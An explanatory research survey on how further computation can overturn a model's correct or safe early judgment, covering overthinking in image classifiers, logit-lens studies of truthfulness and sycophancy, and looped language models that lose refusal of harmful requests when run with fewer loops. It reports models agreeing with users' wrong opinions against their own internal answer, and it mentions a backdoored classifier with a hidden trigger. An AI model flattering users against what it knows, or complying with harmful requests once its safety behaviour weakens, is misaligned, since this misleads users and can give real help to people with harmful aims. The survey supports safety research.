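# When further computation reverses a model's correct or safe early judgment

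## What it means for further computation to reverse an early judgment

A neural network computes its output in stages, and an observer can often read an answer or decision from it before the last stage has run. This is the network's early judgment. Further computation usually confirms a correct early judgment or repairs a wrong one, which is why developers build deeper networks and let language models reason at length. But it sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one, a refusal of a dangerous request into help with it, or an honest reply into a dishonest one. A reversal is a change from a correct or safe early judgment to a wrong or unsafe final output.

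In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4 that it had an apple and an orange. They mentioned a riddle giving a 61% probability that the fruits were of two particular varieties, then asked how many fruits there were. The model answered questions like this correctly nearly every time without written reasoning. When it reasoned at length, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90%, because its reasoning kept returning to the irrelevant numbers. Accuracy on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks did not fall in this way.

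### Layers, loops and tokens

A model can use more computation on an input by passing it through more layers, repeating the same layers more times, or writing more text before it answers. Each of these requires a different method for reading the early judgment.

A conventional network is a stack of layers, each with its own weights, and only the last layer produces an output. To get an answer sooner, engineers usually attach a small extra classifier, typically one or two layers deep, to the internal state at an intermediate layer and train it on the same task (Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues, 2020, *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?*). The system makes an early exit when it returns that classifier's answer and skips the remaining layers. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, added six such classifiers to image-recognition networks, after roughly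 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90% of the computation. In one version they froze the original weights so that training the classifiers could not change the original network's predictions.

Recurrent-depth models, also known as looped models, apply one block of layers several times. Each pass through the block is a loop. If $x$ is the input and $h_k$ is the internal state after $k$ loops, then $h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x)$, with the same $f$ every time. Whoever runs the model can choose how many loops to use. Much of the research uses two released model families, Ouro and Huginn. Ouro runs its whole stack of layers four times, while Huginn repeats only a middle block and averaged 32 repetitions in training. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* that every loop ends at the same place in the network, so the model's own output head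 can decode the state after any loop. In an ordinary language model, the output head never learned to decode intermediate states, so reading them this way is only approximate.

The loop reading has two versions, which can disagree. Olszowiec and colleagues decode every loop of one complete run. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) have the model write its whole reply with fewer loops, so the reply is what users of a cheaper deployment would receive. With this second method, an error in an early word carries over into all the later ones.

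The third route is the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. Its length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the reasoning budget is the number of tokens or the effort setting that the model gets. Researchers read an early judgment here by cutting the chain at some point and making the model reply at once, which produces a forced answer. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) did this before the first step of the reasoning and after every step. They appended a sentence in which the model announces that it has suddenly found the answer, opened an answer box for it to fill, and had a second model extract what it wrote. They call the surplus reasoning verbose overthinking if the model reached the right answer early and kept it, and harmful overthinking if the model reached the right answer but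 finished with a wrong one.

### What probes and forced answers measure

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's internal state without changing the model. Azizi and colleagues fitted a probe to the state after each loop to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

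A probe learns to predict whatever its training data labels. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on the answer the model went on to give, so they predict that answer whether or not it is correct. The paper compared them with answers the model was forced to give at the same points in its reasoning, using two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Probes worked well when they pooled the states across the text so far, but did little better than chance on a single token's state. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions call for recall, both the pooled probe and the forced answers recovered the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, long before another language model could find it in the written text. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates. This suggests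 that on hard questions the model may not form a meaningful judgment until late in its reasoning.

Probes and forced answers can both mislead. A successful probe shows that the internal state contains some information, but not that the model uses it. To establish use, an experimenter has to alter the state and see whether the behaviour changes. With forced answers, the forcing text might itself disturb the reply. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, checked this on chains that also produced an answer without the forcing text, and the two answers were both right or both wrong in 85.7% of cases. They also counted more lost answers when they forced answers more often, finding five in 240 chains at intervals of 512 tokens and seven at intervals of 256.

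Some of the reversals on multiple-choice questions may be lucky guesses that the model later abandoned. With four options, a model that keeps changing its guess will sooner or later land on the right one, and a protocol that tests every step will record an answer found and then lost. But Caldarella and colleagues point out that harmful overthinking was about twice as common on free-form questions as on multiple-choice ones (24% against 11%), even though lucky guesses are least likely on free-form questions. Luck is therefore a poor explanation of the whole effect.

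### Four transitions

Comparing the early judgment with the final answer gives four possible transitions: right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right, and wrong to wrong. Here is an invented example with 100 questions.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early judgment right** | 55 | 8 | 63 |
| **Early judgment wrong** | 17 | 20 | 37 |
| **Total** | 72 | 28 | 100 |

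The model loses eight right answers and gains 17, so the extra computation raises its score from 63 to 72. Reversals are still common. The eight lost answers are 8% of all questions, 13% of the questions the model first got right, and 29% of its final errors. Studies differ in which of these percentages they emphasize. Kaya and colleagues' best-known figure, up to about 50%, is a share of final errors, and the same cases would sound far less alarming as a share of all images.

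Someone with the answer key could stop the model early on those eight questions, let it continue on the others, and score 80. This is called oracle stopping. A halting rule decides during the computation whether to stop and answer, and no such rule can beat oracle stopping. Stopping early on every question would score 63. Compared with always letting the model finish, a perfect halting rule raises the score by eight points in this example, and always stopping early lowers it by nine.

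Further loops lower accuracy in some models and raise it in others. *SanSi* (2026) describes a looped model trained with eight loops. Between the eighth and the sixteenth loop, it lost a right answer on 5.1% of questions, gained one on 3.3%, and switched from one wrong answer to another on 2.4%. Olszowiec and colleagues tested how well each loop predicts the next token of a prompt. They ran the smaller reasoning-tuned Ouro model for six loops instead of its usual four, and the loops made a correct first guess wrong in 9.1% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 7.0%. On the same test, Huginn's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 62.0% and did not fall back.

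Whether further computation causes such losses seems to depend a good deal on the model's design. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to noisy updates that overwrite correct intermediate results. The paper's small network keeps a running summary of its earlier states, and it continued to improve on hard Sudoku puzzles past 20,000 steps.

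The table can also be used to check published counts, because gains minus losses must equal the change in accuracy. In *SanSi*, gains of 3.3 points and losses of 5.1 match the reported 1.8-point fall in accuracy. The figures in *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) are inconsistent. That study followed a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 60 competition problems and counted every change of answer as the reasoning budget grew. It lists 24 gains and 79 losses between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, a net loss of 55. But its accuracy figures imply that only about 33 of the 60 problems were right at 12,000 tokens, and accuracy then fell by less than one point. The study's main finding, that losses overtake gains at around 7,000 tokens, is based on these counts and needs other evidence to support it.

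### Why refusal and honesty need other measures

A refusal is correct only when the request is harmful. A model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but it should not refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. If further computation changes a refusal into an answer, the change reverses a correct judgment in the first case and corrects a mistaken one in the second. A model that only becomes less likely to refuse as it computes will show both kinds of change.

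Safety thus takes two error rates. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that get real help, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model turns down. Either one alone is easy to drive to zero, by refusing everything or by refusing nothing. Azizi and colleagues combine the two kinds of request in what they call the refusal gap:

$$D = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless})$$

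The refusal gap is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones, so a model that always refuses and a model that never does both score zero. After standard safety training, the smaller Ouro model, run for a single loop, helped with only 0.9% of harmful requests, but it also refused 86.5% of harmless ones, and its refusal gap was 0.118. Both refusal rates are still needed alongside the gap, because a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and 58% of harmless ones has the same gap as one that refuses 45% and 5%, even though the second gives far more help to people with harmful aims.

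Some replies also neither refuse nor comply with a harmful request. A model limited to very few loops, for example, may produce repetitive text that an automatic judge can misclassify as compliance. Azizi and colleagues therefore discarded highly repetitive replies before scoring the rest.

A reply is honest if it matches what the model itself has concluded, even if that conclusion is false. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) studies reasoning models under adversarial pressure and separates honest errors from wrong replies that depart from the model's reasoning. It checks whether the written reasoning still reaches the right answer at the first round in which a previously right answer turns wrong. If it does, the fault lies in the step from reasoning to reply, which a count of changed answers would not show. This method assumes that the written reasoning accurately records what the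 model has concluded, and Boppana and colleagues' results on easy questions give some reason to doubt that it always does.

### Cause, and warning in time

Finding reversals leaves two questions open: does the extra computation cause them, and could anyone tell in time to stop?

Long reasoning and wrong answers go together partly because hard questions produce both. Gema and colleagues addressed this in two ways. In their "natural" set-up, they sampled five replies to each question and ranked them by length, so they were comparing replies to the same question. However, a reply that went wrong for some other reason may also run long. In their "controlled" set-up, they set the length themselves by asking for a given reasoning budget, but an instruction to think harder may change more than the length.

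The details of such set-ups can affect what a result means. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) ran four models under seven token limits, from 64 to 4,096. More questions went from wrong to right than from right to wrong throughout, but even excluding replies cut short by the limit, between 3 and 19% of questions went from right to wrong at some higher limit. The limit only cuts replies off, though, and the settings were meant to make the output deterministic, so a reply that ends within 512 tokens should be identical under a limit of 1,024. The higher limit therefore cannot have caused those losses unless something else changed between runs, such as small numerical differences on the server.

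With layers and loops, the later computation clearly changes the output, because the input and the weights stay the same. It is uncertain whether the early reading was a judgment the network would have acted on or only information that a classifier could extract.

Oracle stopping requires an answer key, which is missing in real use. Kaya and colleagues found a problem with using confidence, the obvious substitute. When their networks reached a correct internal prediction and later lost it, confidence in that prediction averaged about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct predictions. A rule that stops at high confidence therefore lets many of these cases continue to the wrong answer. In *Conserved Verdicts*, Zhou and colleagues argue that a halting rule has to compare two probabilities, the commitment (that the current answer is correct) and the verdict (that the eventual answer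 will be correct). Deciding when to stop is even harder for refusals, because a rule that stops at the first sign of refusal would also lock in every mistaken refusal that further computation might have corrected.

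## Answers that are right at a middle layer and wrong at the last

The idea that a network can reach a right answer and then lose it through further computation comes from image recognition. Kaya and colleagues called this overthinking and looked for it in four standard image classifiers: VGG-16, ResNet-56, Wide ResNet-32-4 and MobileNet. They trained each one to sort tiny photographs into 10 classes (CIFAR-10) or 100 classes (CIFAR-100), and slightly larger photographs into 200 classes (Tiny ImageNet).

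Kaya and colleagues attached six internal classifiers, each with two parts. A pooling step shrinks the layer's output to a grid of at most four by four, and a single fully connected layer turns that grid into class probabilities. They kept the classifiers this simple so that an early right answer would come mostly from the network's own layers.

Overthinking can be wasteful or destructive. It is wasteful when an exit gives the right answer and the remaining layers add nothing. On CIFAR-10, 95% of images did not need the full depth, compared with 81% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on Tiny ImageNet. It is destructive when an exit gives the right answer and the last layer gives a wrong one, which happened for 4% of images on CIFAR-10, 13% on CIFAR-100 and 14% on Tiny ImageNet.

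The paper's most detailed case is VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, with the original weights frozen. All figures below are percentages of all test images.

| Where the first right answer appears | Images | Of these, wrong at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Exit at 15% of the computation | 24 | 3 |
| Exit at 30% | 15 | 4 |
| Exit at 45% | 14 | 3 |
| Exit at 60% | 6 | 2 |
| Exit at 75% | 8 | 3 |
| Exit at 90% | 4 | 1 |
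| Last layer | 4 | 0 |
| Nowhere | 25 | 25 |

The network misclassified 41% of the images. For 16% of all images, or 39% of its errors, an earlier exit had given the right answer. The paper's best-known figure, half of misclassifications, is a maximum. Based on the four networks' average error rates, such cases make up about half of errors on CIFAR-10 but only about a third on Tiny ImageNet.

In the same table, the first exit was right on 24% of the images. The later layers corrected wrong answers on 38% of all images and reversed right ones on 3%. Gains and losses nearly balance only near the end, where the last internal classifier was slightly more accurate than the full network (59.3% against 58.6%).

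To investigate why a later layer would spoil a right answer, Kaya and colleagues found 46 images that only the first classifier got right, and mapped which parts of some of them influenced each prediction. In one image, the first classifier responded to the overall shape of a banana, but the last responded to its exposed tip and chose ice cream. These pictures are hand-picked, and the paper offers this explanation as a hypothesis. The cause is clearer in a network that the experimenters had sabotaged to answer "dog" whenever a picture had a small white square in the corner. On pictures with the square, the fourth classifier was still right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the last 12%. Using the answer from the earliest classifier that was at least 80% confident brought accuracy back up to 84%.

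On ordinary images, a confidence rule recovered much less. With frozen weights, the best threshold raised VGG-16's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 58.6% to 60.4%, although the network had the right answer at some layer for 75% of the images. The paper's larger figure, "up to 8%", appears to be a relative gain. It matches the network's rise from 58.6% to 63.4% after retraining all its weights together with the classifiers, and that retraining improved the network even without the confidence rule.

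### The confusion metric

Since confidence missed so many of these cases, Kaya and colleagues also measured how much the exits disagree with the final output. If $F_i(x)$ is the list of class probabilities at exit $i$ for image $x$, and $F_{\text{final}}(x)$ is the list at the last layer, the confusion score is

$$C(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \lVert F_{\text{final}}(x) - F_i(x) \rVert_1$$

The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. Kaya and colleagues then rescale the score using the mean and standard deviation of the scores on the training images, so that a score of zero is typical.

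For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, the confusion score averaged −0.29 for right answers and 0.71 for wrong ones. Only 5.5% of the errors had a lower confusion score than the average right answer, whereas 24% had a higher final confidence than the average right answer. The confusion score is therefore a better warning of an error than final confidence. But calculating it requires the last layer's output, so it can't save any computation, and it doesn't identify which of the disagreeing answers is correct.

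*Listen to the Layers* (Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues, 2026) builds on a similar idea in a method for language models. The method generates several possible continuations and penalizes those whose internal states change most between neighbouring middle layers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it raised the share of truthful replies on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 66% to 80%. Without the penalty, the method still reached 76.25%, so most of the gain came from comparing several continuations. The penalty accounted for more of the gain in a combined score of truthfulness and informativeness, which rose from 37.8 to 42.2 without it and to 50.2 with it. But on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full method lowered the combined score.

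### False demonstrations

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, extended the question to language models, with prompts whose false labels could induce wrong answers. The task was few-shot classification, in which a prompt lists labeled examples and ends with a new item for the model to label. In the false version, they shifted all the labels by a fixed rule. In a toy task with three classes, every vegetable was labeled "sport", every sport "animal" and every animal "plant/vegetable". They tested eight pretrained and three instruction-tuned models on 14 text datasets, with up to 40 examples per prompt.

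To read each layer, they used the logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020. It takes the internal state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ and applies the last two steps of the model to it, a normalization and the matrix $W_U$ that turns states into scores for every token:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

The method requires no training. Halawi and colleagues corrected for a model's overall bias toward one label. On two-class tasks, they counted an answer as right if the correct label's probability was above its median over the whole dataset. Without this correction, results from the early layers were noisier, but the effect still appeared on most datasets.

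Accuracy tended to rise with depth when the demonstrations were true, and it rose in the same way at first when they were false, but then fell. The paper places this split at the "critical layer", the first layer where the accuracy gap between true and false prompts reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

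Switching off the layers after a chosen depth gave these average accuracies, each with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Model (last layer kept) | False labels, full model | False labels, late layers off | True labels, full model | True labels, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (30) | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J (16) | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX (32) | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

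In GPT-J, the early exit gained 10 points on false prompts and lost 1.5 on true ones. It narrowed the gap between true and false prompts from 28 points to 16, so much of the damage was already present by layer 16. In GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, the gain was smaller than the standard error.

Halawi and colleagues then tested which parts of the late layers lower accuracy. A transformer layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Switching off only GPT-J's late attention heads raised accuracy on false prompts to 47.6%, almost as much as removing the late layers altogether. Switching off only the late feed-forward blocks left it at 38.0%. In GPT-NeoX, switching off the late heads did not help.

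Some of these heads, which the paper calls false induction heads, attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item and raise the probability of those labels. The experimenters removed the five GPT-J heads that did this most strongly on the toy task, about 1% of the model's heads. On the 14 other datasets, this closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between true and false prompts, and accuracy on true prompts fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped. This is much better evidence than the layer curves because the experiment alters the model and tests the heads on different tasks from the one used to select them.

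One could object that the later layers made no mistake. A prompt that labels every vegetable "sport" might be setting up a new code, and few-shot prompts are meant to teach a model such patterns. Halawi and colleagues address this with a test on film reviews, in which they replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Early exits then did no better than chance, so the early right answers depended on the ordinary meaning of the labels. The early layers seem to apply that meaning, while the later ones apply the meaning set by the prompt. Early exits also beat the full model when the labels were random, and the objection is harder to make there because random labels contain no code to learn.

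The effect also depends on wording. On the film reviews, accuracy rose and then fell for ten of the 15 prompt formats but not for four others, and the remaining format performed poorly whether the labels were true or false.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used the logit lens in a related test of flattery, with questions on which the user states a wrong opinion. It compared the cases in which the model agreed with those in which it disagreed. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the difference between the two groups was largest at a middle layer, where it was 127% and 89% larger, respectively, than at the last layer. In Llama-3.1-70B, the paper's largest model, the difference kept growing until the last layer, so the paper found no late override there.

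### TRACE: truthful candidates that lose at the end

Ranade (2026), in *TRACE*, looked for the same pattern without planting false examples. TRACE reads 15 models from eight families with the logit lens and scores every candidate answer at every layer. It then applies fixed rules to decide whether an earlier reading should replace the last layer's choice. The tests use TruthfulQA and two parts of HaluEval, a set of questions and summaries that pair a true answer with a false one.

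One TruthfulQA question asks what personality people born in the Year of the Snake have. The truthful candidate answer rejects the premise, and the others are astrological stereotypes such as "cunning". All 15 models chose a stereotype at the last layer. In most of them, the truthful answer had been competitive or ahead at an earlier layer, as early as layer 3 in some and as late as layer 31 in one. TRACE restored the truthful answer in 12 models, left the wrong answer unchanged in two, and switched to a different false answer in one. According to the example's caption, support for the truthful answer emerges in all 15 models, but the accompanying text describes it as weak throughout in Gemma-3-4B.

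This is a single question, and Ranade does not count how often a truthful candidate leads and then loses across the whole test set. The nearest figure is that TRACE replaced the last layer's choice with a middle layer's on 37.4% of TruthfulQA questions, averaged over the models. But not every replacement recovered a truthful answer that the last layer had lost. According to the paper's ablations, the replacements raised accuracy by about 6.3 points net, or one additional right answer for every six replacements. The other five either exchanged one false answer for another or cancelled each other out, with as many right answers lost as gained.

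TRACE as a whole improved all 45 combinations of model and benchmark, by 12.3 points on average. But the largest gains came from HaluEval, and they are hard to interpret as recovered judgments. Every HaluEval question has two candidates, so guessing scores 50%, yet 13 of the 15 models scored below that on the summaries. Gemma-3-1B scored 30.2% before correction and 77.4% after, while reversing all its original choices would have given 69.8%. A model so far below chance has a systematic bias in how it scores the candidates, and a correction can exploit that bias whether or not any earlier layer favored the correct one.

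In six of the models, one of TRACE's rules falls back on the reading at layer 0, the input before any layer has processed it, when confidence at the last layer is low. Elsewhere the method excludes this reading on the grounds that it reflects the input token rather than evidence the model has built up. Any gains from the fallback therefore don't come from recovering an answer that the network worked out and later dropped.

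When Ranade overrode the last layer on every question, using the rule that picks a middle layer, average accuracy fell 3.1 points below that of the uncorrected models, and 25 of the 45 combinations got worse. So the middle layers are not more truthful in general, as Ranade also argues.

### Choosing the best layer afterwards

All these studies look at many layers, and someone who has the answer key can nearly always find one that was right. Suppose a network ends with a wrong answer, and each of $m$ earlier readings has an independent probability $p$ of being right. The probability that at least one is right is

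$$1 - (1 - p)^m$$

Six random guesses among the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 would include the right one 47% of the time, which is close to the reported half. With the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, they would do so only 3% of the time. Real exits are neither random nor independent, so this does not show that the CIFAR-10 result is luck, but the count alone cannot rule it out. On Tiny ImageNet, random guessing explains very little of the 39%. Another kind of luck remains even there, because a network that wavers between two plausible classes will often choose the right one at some exit.

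The same problem arises when researchers choose one layer for a whole dataset. *When Less Compute Is More* (2026) tested three pretrained models that detect outliers. No fixed exit layer clearly beat the last layer on average. Choosing the best layer for each dataset from the results raised average performance by 4.7 to 7.3%. Like the oracle stopping described earlier, these gains are an upper limit, and part of them may be noise.

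Halawi and colleagues gave themselves less freedom, since they used one exit layer per model across all datasets. Still, that layer ranged from layer 5 in one Pythia model to layer 36 in GPT2-XL. In four of the 11 models, the chosen exit beat the full model on only 11 of 16 tasks. A fair coin gives at least 11 heads in 16 tosses about one time in ten, and picking the layer makes such a result more likely by chance. The results for GPT-J (15 of 16) and Llama2-7B (all 16) are much harder to explain by chance.

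A fairer test fixes the exit rule in advance and compares it with the full model on the same items. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images, and adds an exit at a random layer as a control. If the random layer does as well as the favoured one, the favoured layer has no special advantage. The paper also found that how strongly a middle layer leaned towards "yes" or "no" predicted errors on the MME benchmark barely better than chance, scoring 0.5 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The last layer's lean scored 0.75 to 0.84 on MME and a second benchmark.

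Rules that work without an answer key have so far recovered little of the accuracy lost when later layers overturn correct answers. In *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024), a rule based on the expected accuracy at each exit raised a small image network's accuracy from 71.64% at full depth to 71.81%, using about half the layers. Other work, such as *Fast yet Safe* (2024), sets exit thresholds that guarantee a limit on the risk. How early an answer settles is also a weak guide to whether it is right. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) found that wrong answers settle slightly later than right ones in five language models, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3.

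Newer language models may offer fewer opportunities to exit early. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) tested an exit rule that was given, in advance, the similarity between each layer's output and the last layer's. Even with a loss of up to 5% in accuracy allowed, the rule could not skip enough layers to justify that loss.

### Whether a decoded answer was ever the model's answer

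The logit lens is only an approximation, because an ordinary model's output step isn't trained to decode middle layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a middle layer may organize its information quite differently from the last one. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that the model may not use the top-ranked token at a middle layer, and that information it does use may never appear as a top-ranked token. A right answer at a middle layer might therefore be an artifact of the lens.

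Halawi and colleagues argue that the lens is at least stricter than a trained probe, because a probe can find the answer in any pattern, while the lens finds it only along directions that the model itself later decodes. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) provides some independent support. It compared the lens with Patchscopes, a technique that transplants a state into another prompt and observes what the model then writes. The two methods agreed on 75.6% of reasoning steps at middle layers, and in nearly all the disagreements the lens had missed a correct answer that Patchscopes found.

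That reassurance does not hold for every model and task. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) measured how far middle layers lean towards the wrong answer on pairs of prompts that differ only in a word such as "not". For a Llama model, the lean was 0.72 when measured with the lens but 0.023 when measured by transplanting the states, so nearly all of the apparent lean came from the lens.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, test most directly whether a model knows an answer that can be decoded from its layers. They gave models of one to eight billion parameters factual questions, such as where a person was born, and examined the cases where the model did not choose the first token of the right answer. They counted the right token as readable only if it scored higher in the middle layers than the answers to other questions of the same kind, which ruled out a general preference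 for city names. They used the plain lens, a corrected lens and a trained probe, and checked the probe against one trained on random labels. The right token was still readable in a substantial fraction of the failures.

They then strengthened the right answer in the final state to the level typical of the model's successes. In most of the models, the right first token then ranked first in the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. Being able to decode the right first token therefore does not mean the model could have given the right answer had it stopped sooner. Small technical choices also affect the results. An earlier version of the paper normalized the final state twice, which distorted several numbers and one conclusion.

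The suppression varies in size where researchers have traced it to particular components. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied models that miscount the letters in a word even though a probe can read the correct count from their activations. In Qwen2.5-3B, three components in the last two layers reduced the correct answer's probability by about 4, 9 and 8 percentage points. In a Llama model, a single component accounted for nearly all of a 7.5-point reduction.

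### Errors that start early and answers that arrive late

In many errors, no earlier layer holds a right answer to go back to. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) traced a model's wrong answers on 73 sound clips and found that the wrong concept had become dominant before the output layer in 84.9% of them. In more than half, this happened within the first fifth of the network and later layers carried the wrong concept forward, so an early exit would have returned the same mistake.

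Late layers can also repair wrong answers. Deng studied 17 models and found that middle layers often lean towards the wrong answer before the last layers correct it. To test whether the late layers make this correction, Deng switched off the contribution of the last 15% of layers in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy on the "not" pairs fell only from 98% to 95%, but as the account predicts, answers changed more often where the wrong lean had been stronger. In the third of pairs with the strongest wrong lean, 11% of answers changed, compared with none in the third with the weakest. On questions about who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%.

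In arithmetic, the correct answer may not emerge until the late layers. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tracked additions through a model whose final layer is layer 44. For small sums, the correct result became the top candidate around layers 32 to 34. For large sums, it appeared only around layers 35 to 40, and its probability rose sharply at the last layer. The numbers that the middle layers ranked highest before then were unrelated to the correct sum.

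## Refusal at different depths in models that repeat their layers

Looped models avoid most of the decoding problems that affect ordinary networks. Their operators can also run fewer loops to make each reply cheaper and faster, but Azizi and colleagues found that doing so can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Huginn feeds the input back in at every loop, while Ouro takes it only at the start, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers*, so each later loop of Ouro works only on the state from the previous one. A single loop of Ouro is already a deep network, with 24 layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter version and 48 in the 2.6-billion-parameter version, according to its makers, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. Each size comes in a base version and a "Thinking"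 version with extra training in written reasoning.

### What halving the loops does

Azizi and colleagues used 260 harmful requests from three public test sets (JailbreakBench, AdvBench and XSTest) and 200 harmless ones. Half of the harmless requests match JailbreakBench's harmful ones in topic, so a model can't tell those apart by topic alone. A second model, trained to judge safety, labelled every reply, alongside a simple check for openings such as "I cannot". The filter for repetitive text discarded a reply if more than 25% of its three-word sequences repeated earlier ones, or if more than 2% of its pairs of adjacent words were the same word twice.

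These results are for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, which normally runs four loops. The test used 120 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

| Loops | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Refusal gap | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2% | 17.3% | 0.133 | 30.8% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 6.2% | 0.644 | 69.2% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 0.827 | 77.5% |

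The two-loop row matters most in practice. An operator who halved the computation and tested only the maths would see the model solve ten fewer of the 120 problems, but would miss that harmful compliance had become 5.3 times as common.

The one-loop figure of 62.2% is less reliable. The filter kept only 98 of the 260 replies to harmful requests, and about 61 of those gave real help. That is 23% of all 260 requests, compared with 20% at two loops. Most of the jump from 20.5% at two loops to 62.2% at one therefore comes from excluding broken replies. Using a larger judge from the same family also lowered the one-loop figure to 46.9%, though the trend across depths was the same.

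Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the larger model, gives better evidence about a single loop, because 96% of its one-loop replies passed the filter. Its harmful compliance was 34.4% at one loop and 3.5% at four. Halving the loops from four to two raised harmful compliance only to 5.4% and barely changed accuracy on GSM8K.

Azizi and colleagues argue that refusal disappears before ordinary ability does. At one loop, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 40% of its maths accuracy but only 16% of its refusal gap, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed smaller differences in the same direction, but their intervals include zero, so the claim is well supported in only one of the three models.

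To test whether any loss of computation has the same effect, the experimenters removed layers from ordinary models. Qwen3-1.7B, with two of its 28 layers removed, kept 63% of its maths accuracy and 89% of its refusal gap, the opposite order from the models that repeat their layers. But the filter passed only 35% of its replies to harmful requests. Removing a layer with its own weights is also cruder than skipping a repeat, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

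Huginn shows the effect over a longer range of loops. As released, it refuses too little to be a useful test, so Azizi and colleagues gave it standard safety training at full depth. Its rate of harmful compliance was then 19.4% at four loops, 4.0% at eight and 3.1% at the full 32.

### Whether the measurement causes the effect

Fewer loops also change the length and form of a reply, which could mislead a judge. Azizi and colleagues therefore measured the effect in four ways:

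- **Plain generation:** the model wrote up to 512 tokens.
- **Forced answer:** they capped the reasoning and scored only the answer that followed.
- **Equal length:** they cut the replies to each prompt to the length of the shortest one at any depth.
- **No generation:** they compared the probability that the model gave to a sentence agreeing to help with the probability of a fixed refusal.

At two or more loops, the three methods that generate text gave refusal gaps within 0.035 of each other. At one loop, the gaps differed by up to 0.156, but all three were much smaller than at full depth.

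The comparison of probabilities gives more mixed evidence. It strongly supports a loss of refusal at one loop in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, which rated agreeing to help as more probable than refusing on 40.5% of harmful requests at four loops and 77.0% at one, while its preferences on harmless requests hardly changed. For Ouro-1.4B, the average margin shifted towards helping at one loop, but the share of harmful requests on which helping was more probable fell slightly, from 89.5% at four loops to 87.0%. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no effect specific to harmful requests, so the evidence that it loses refusal at one loop comes only from its written replies.

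### Harm is readable before refusal works

Probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well after one loop as after four. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the probe scored 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four, and the other two models gave similar results. This is evidence against the idea that shallow models comply because they have not yet detected that a request is harmful.

The model's representation of the distinction changes with depth. For each loop, Azizi and colleagues computed a direction in the space of internal states by subtracting the average state on requests that the model answered from the average on requests that it refused. They compared each loop's direction with the final loop's by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the similarity was 0.49 after one loop, 0.91 after two and 0.99 after three.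 In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it was already 0.84 after one loop, which fits that model's smaller loss of refusal.

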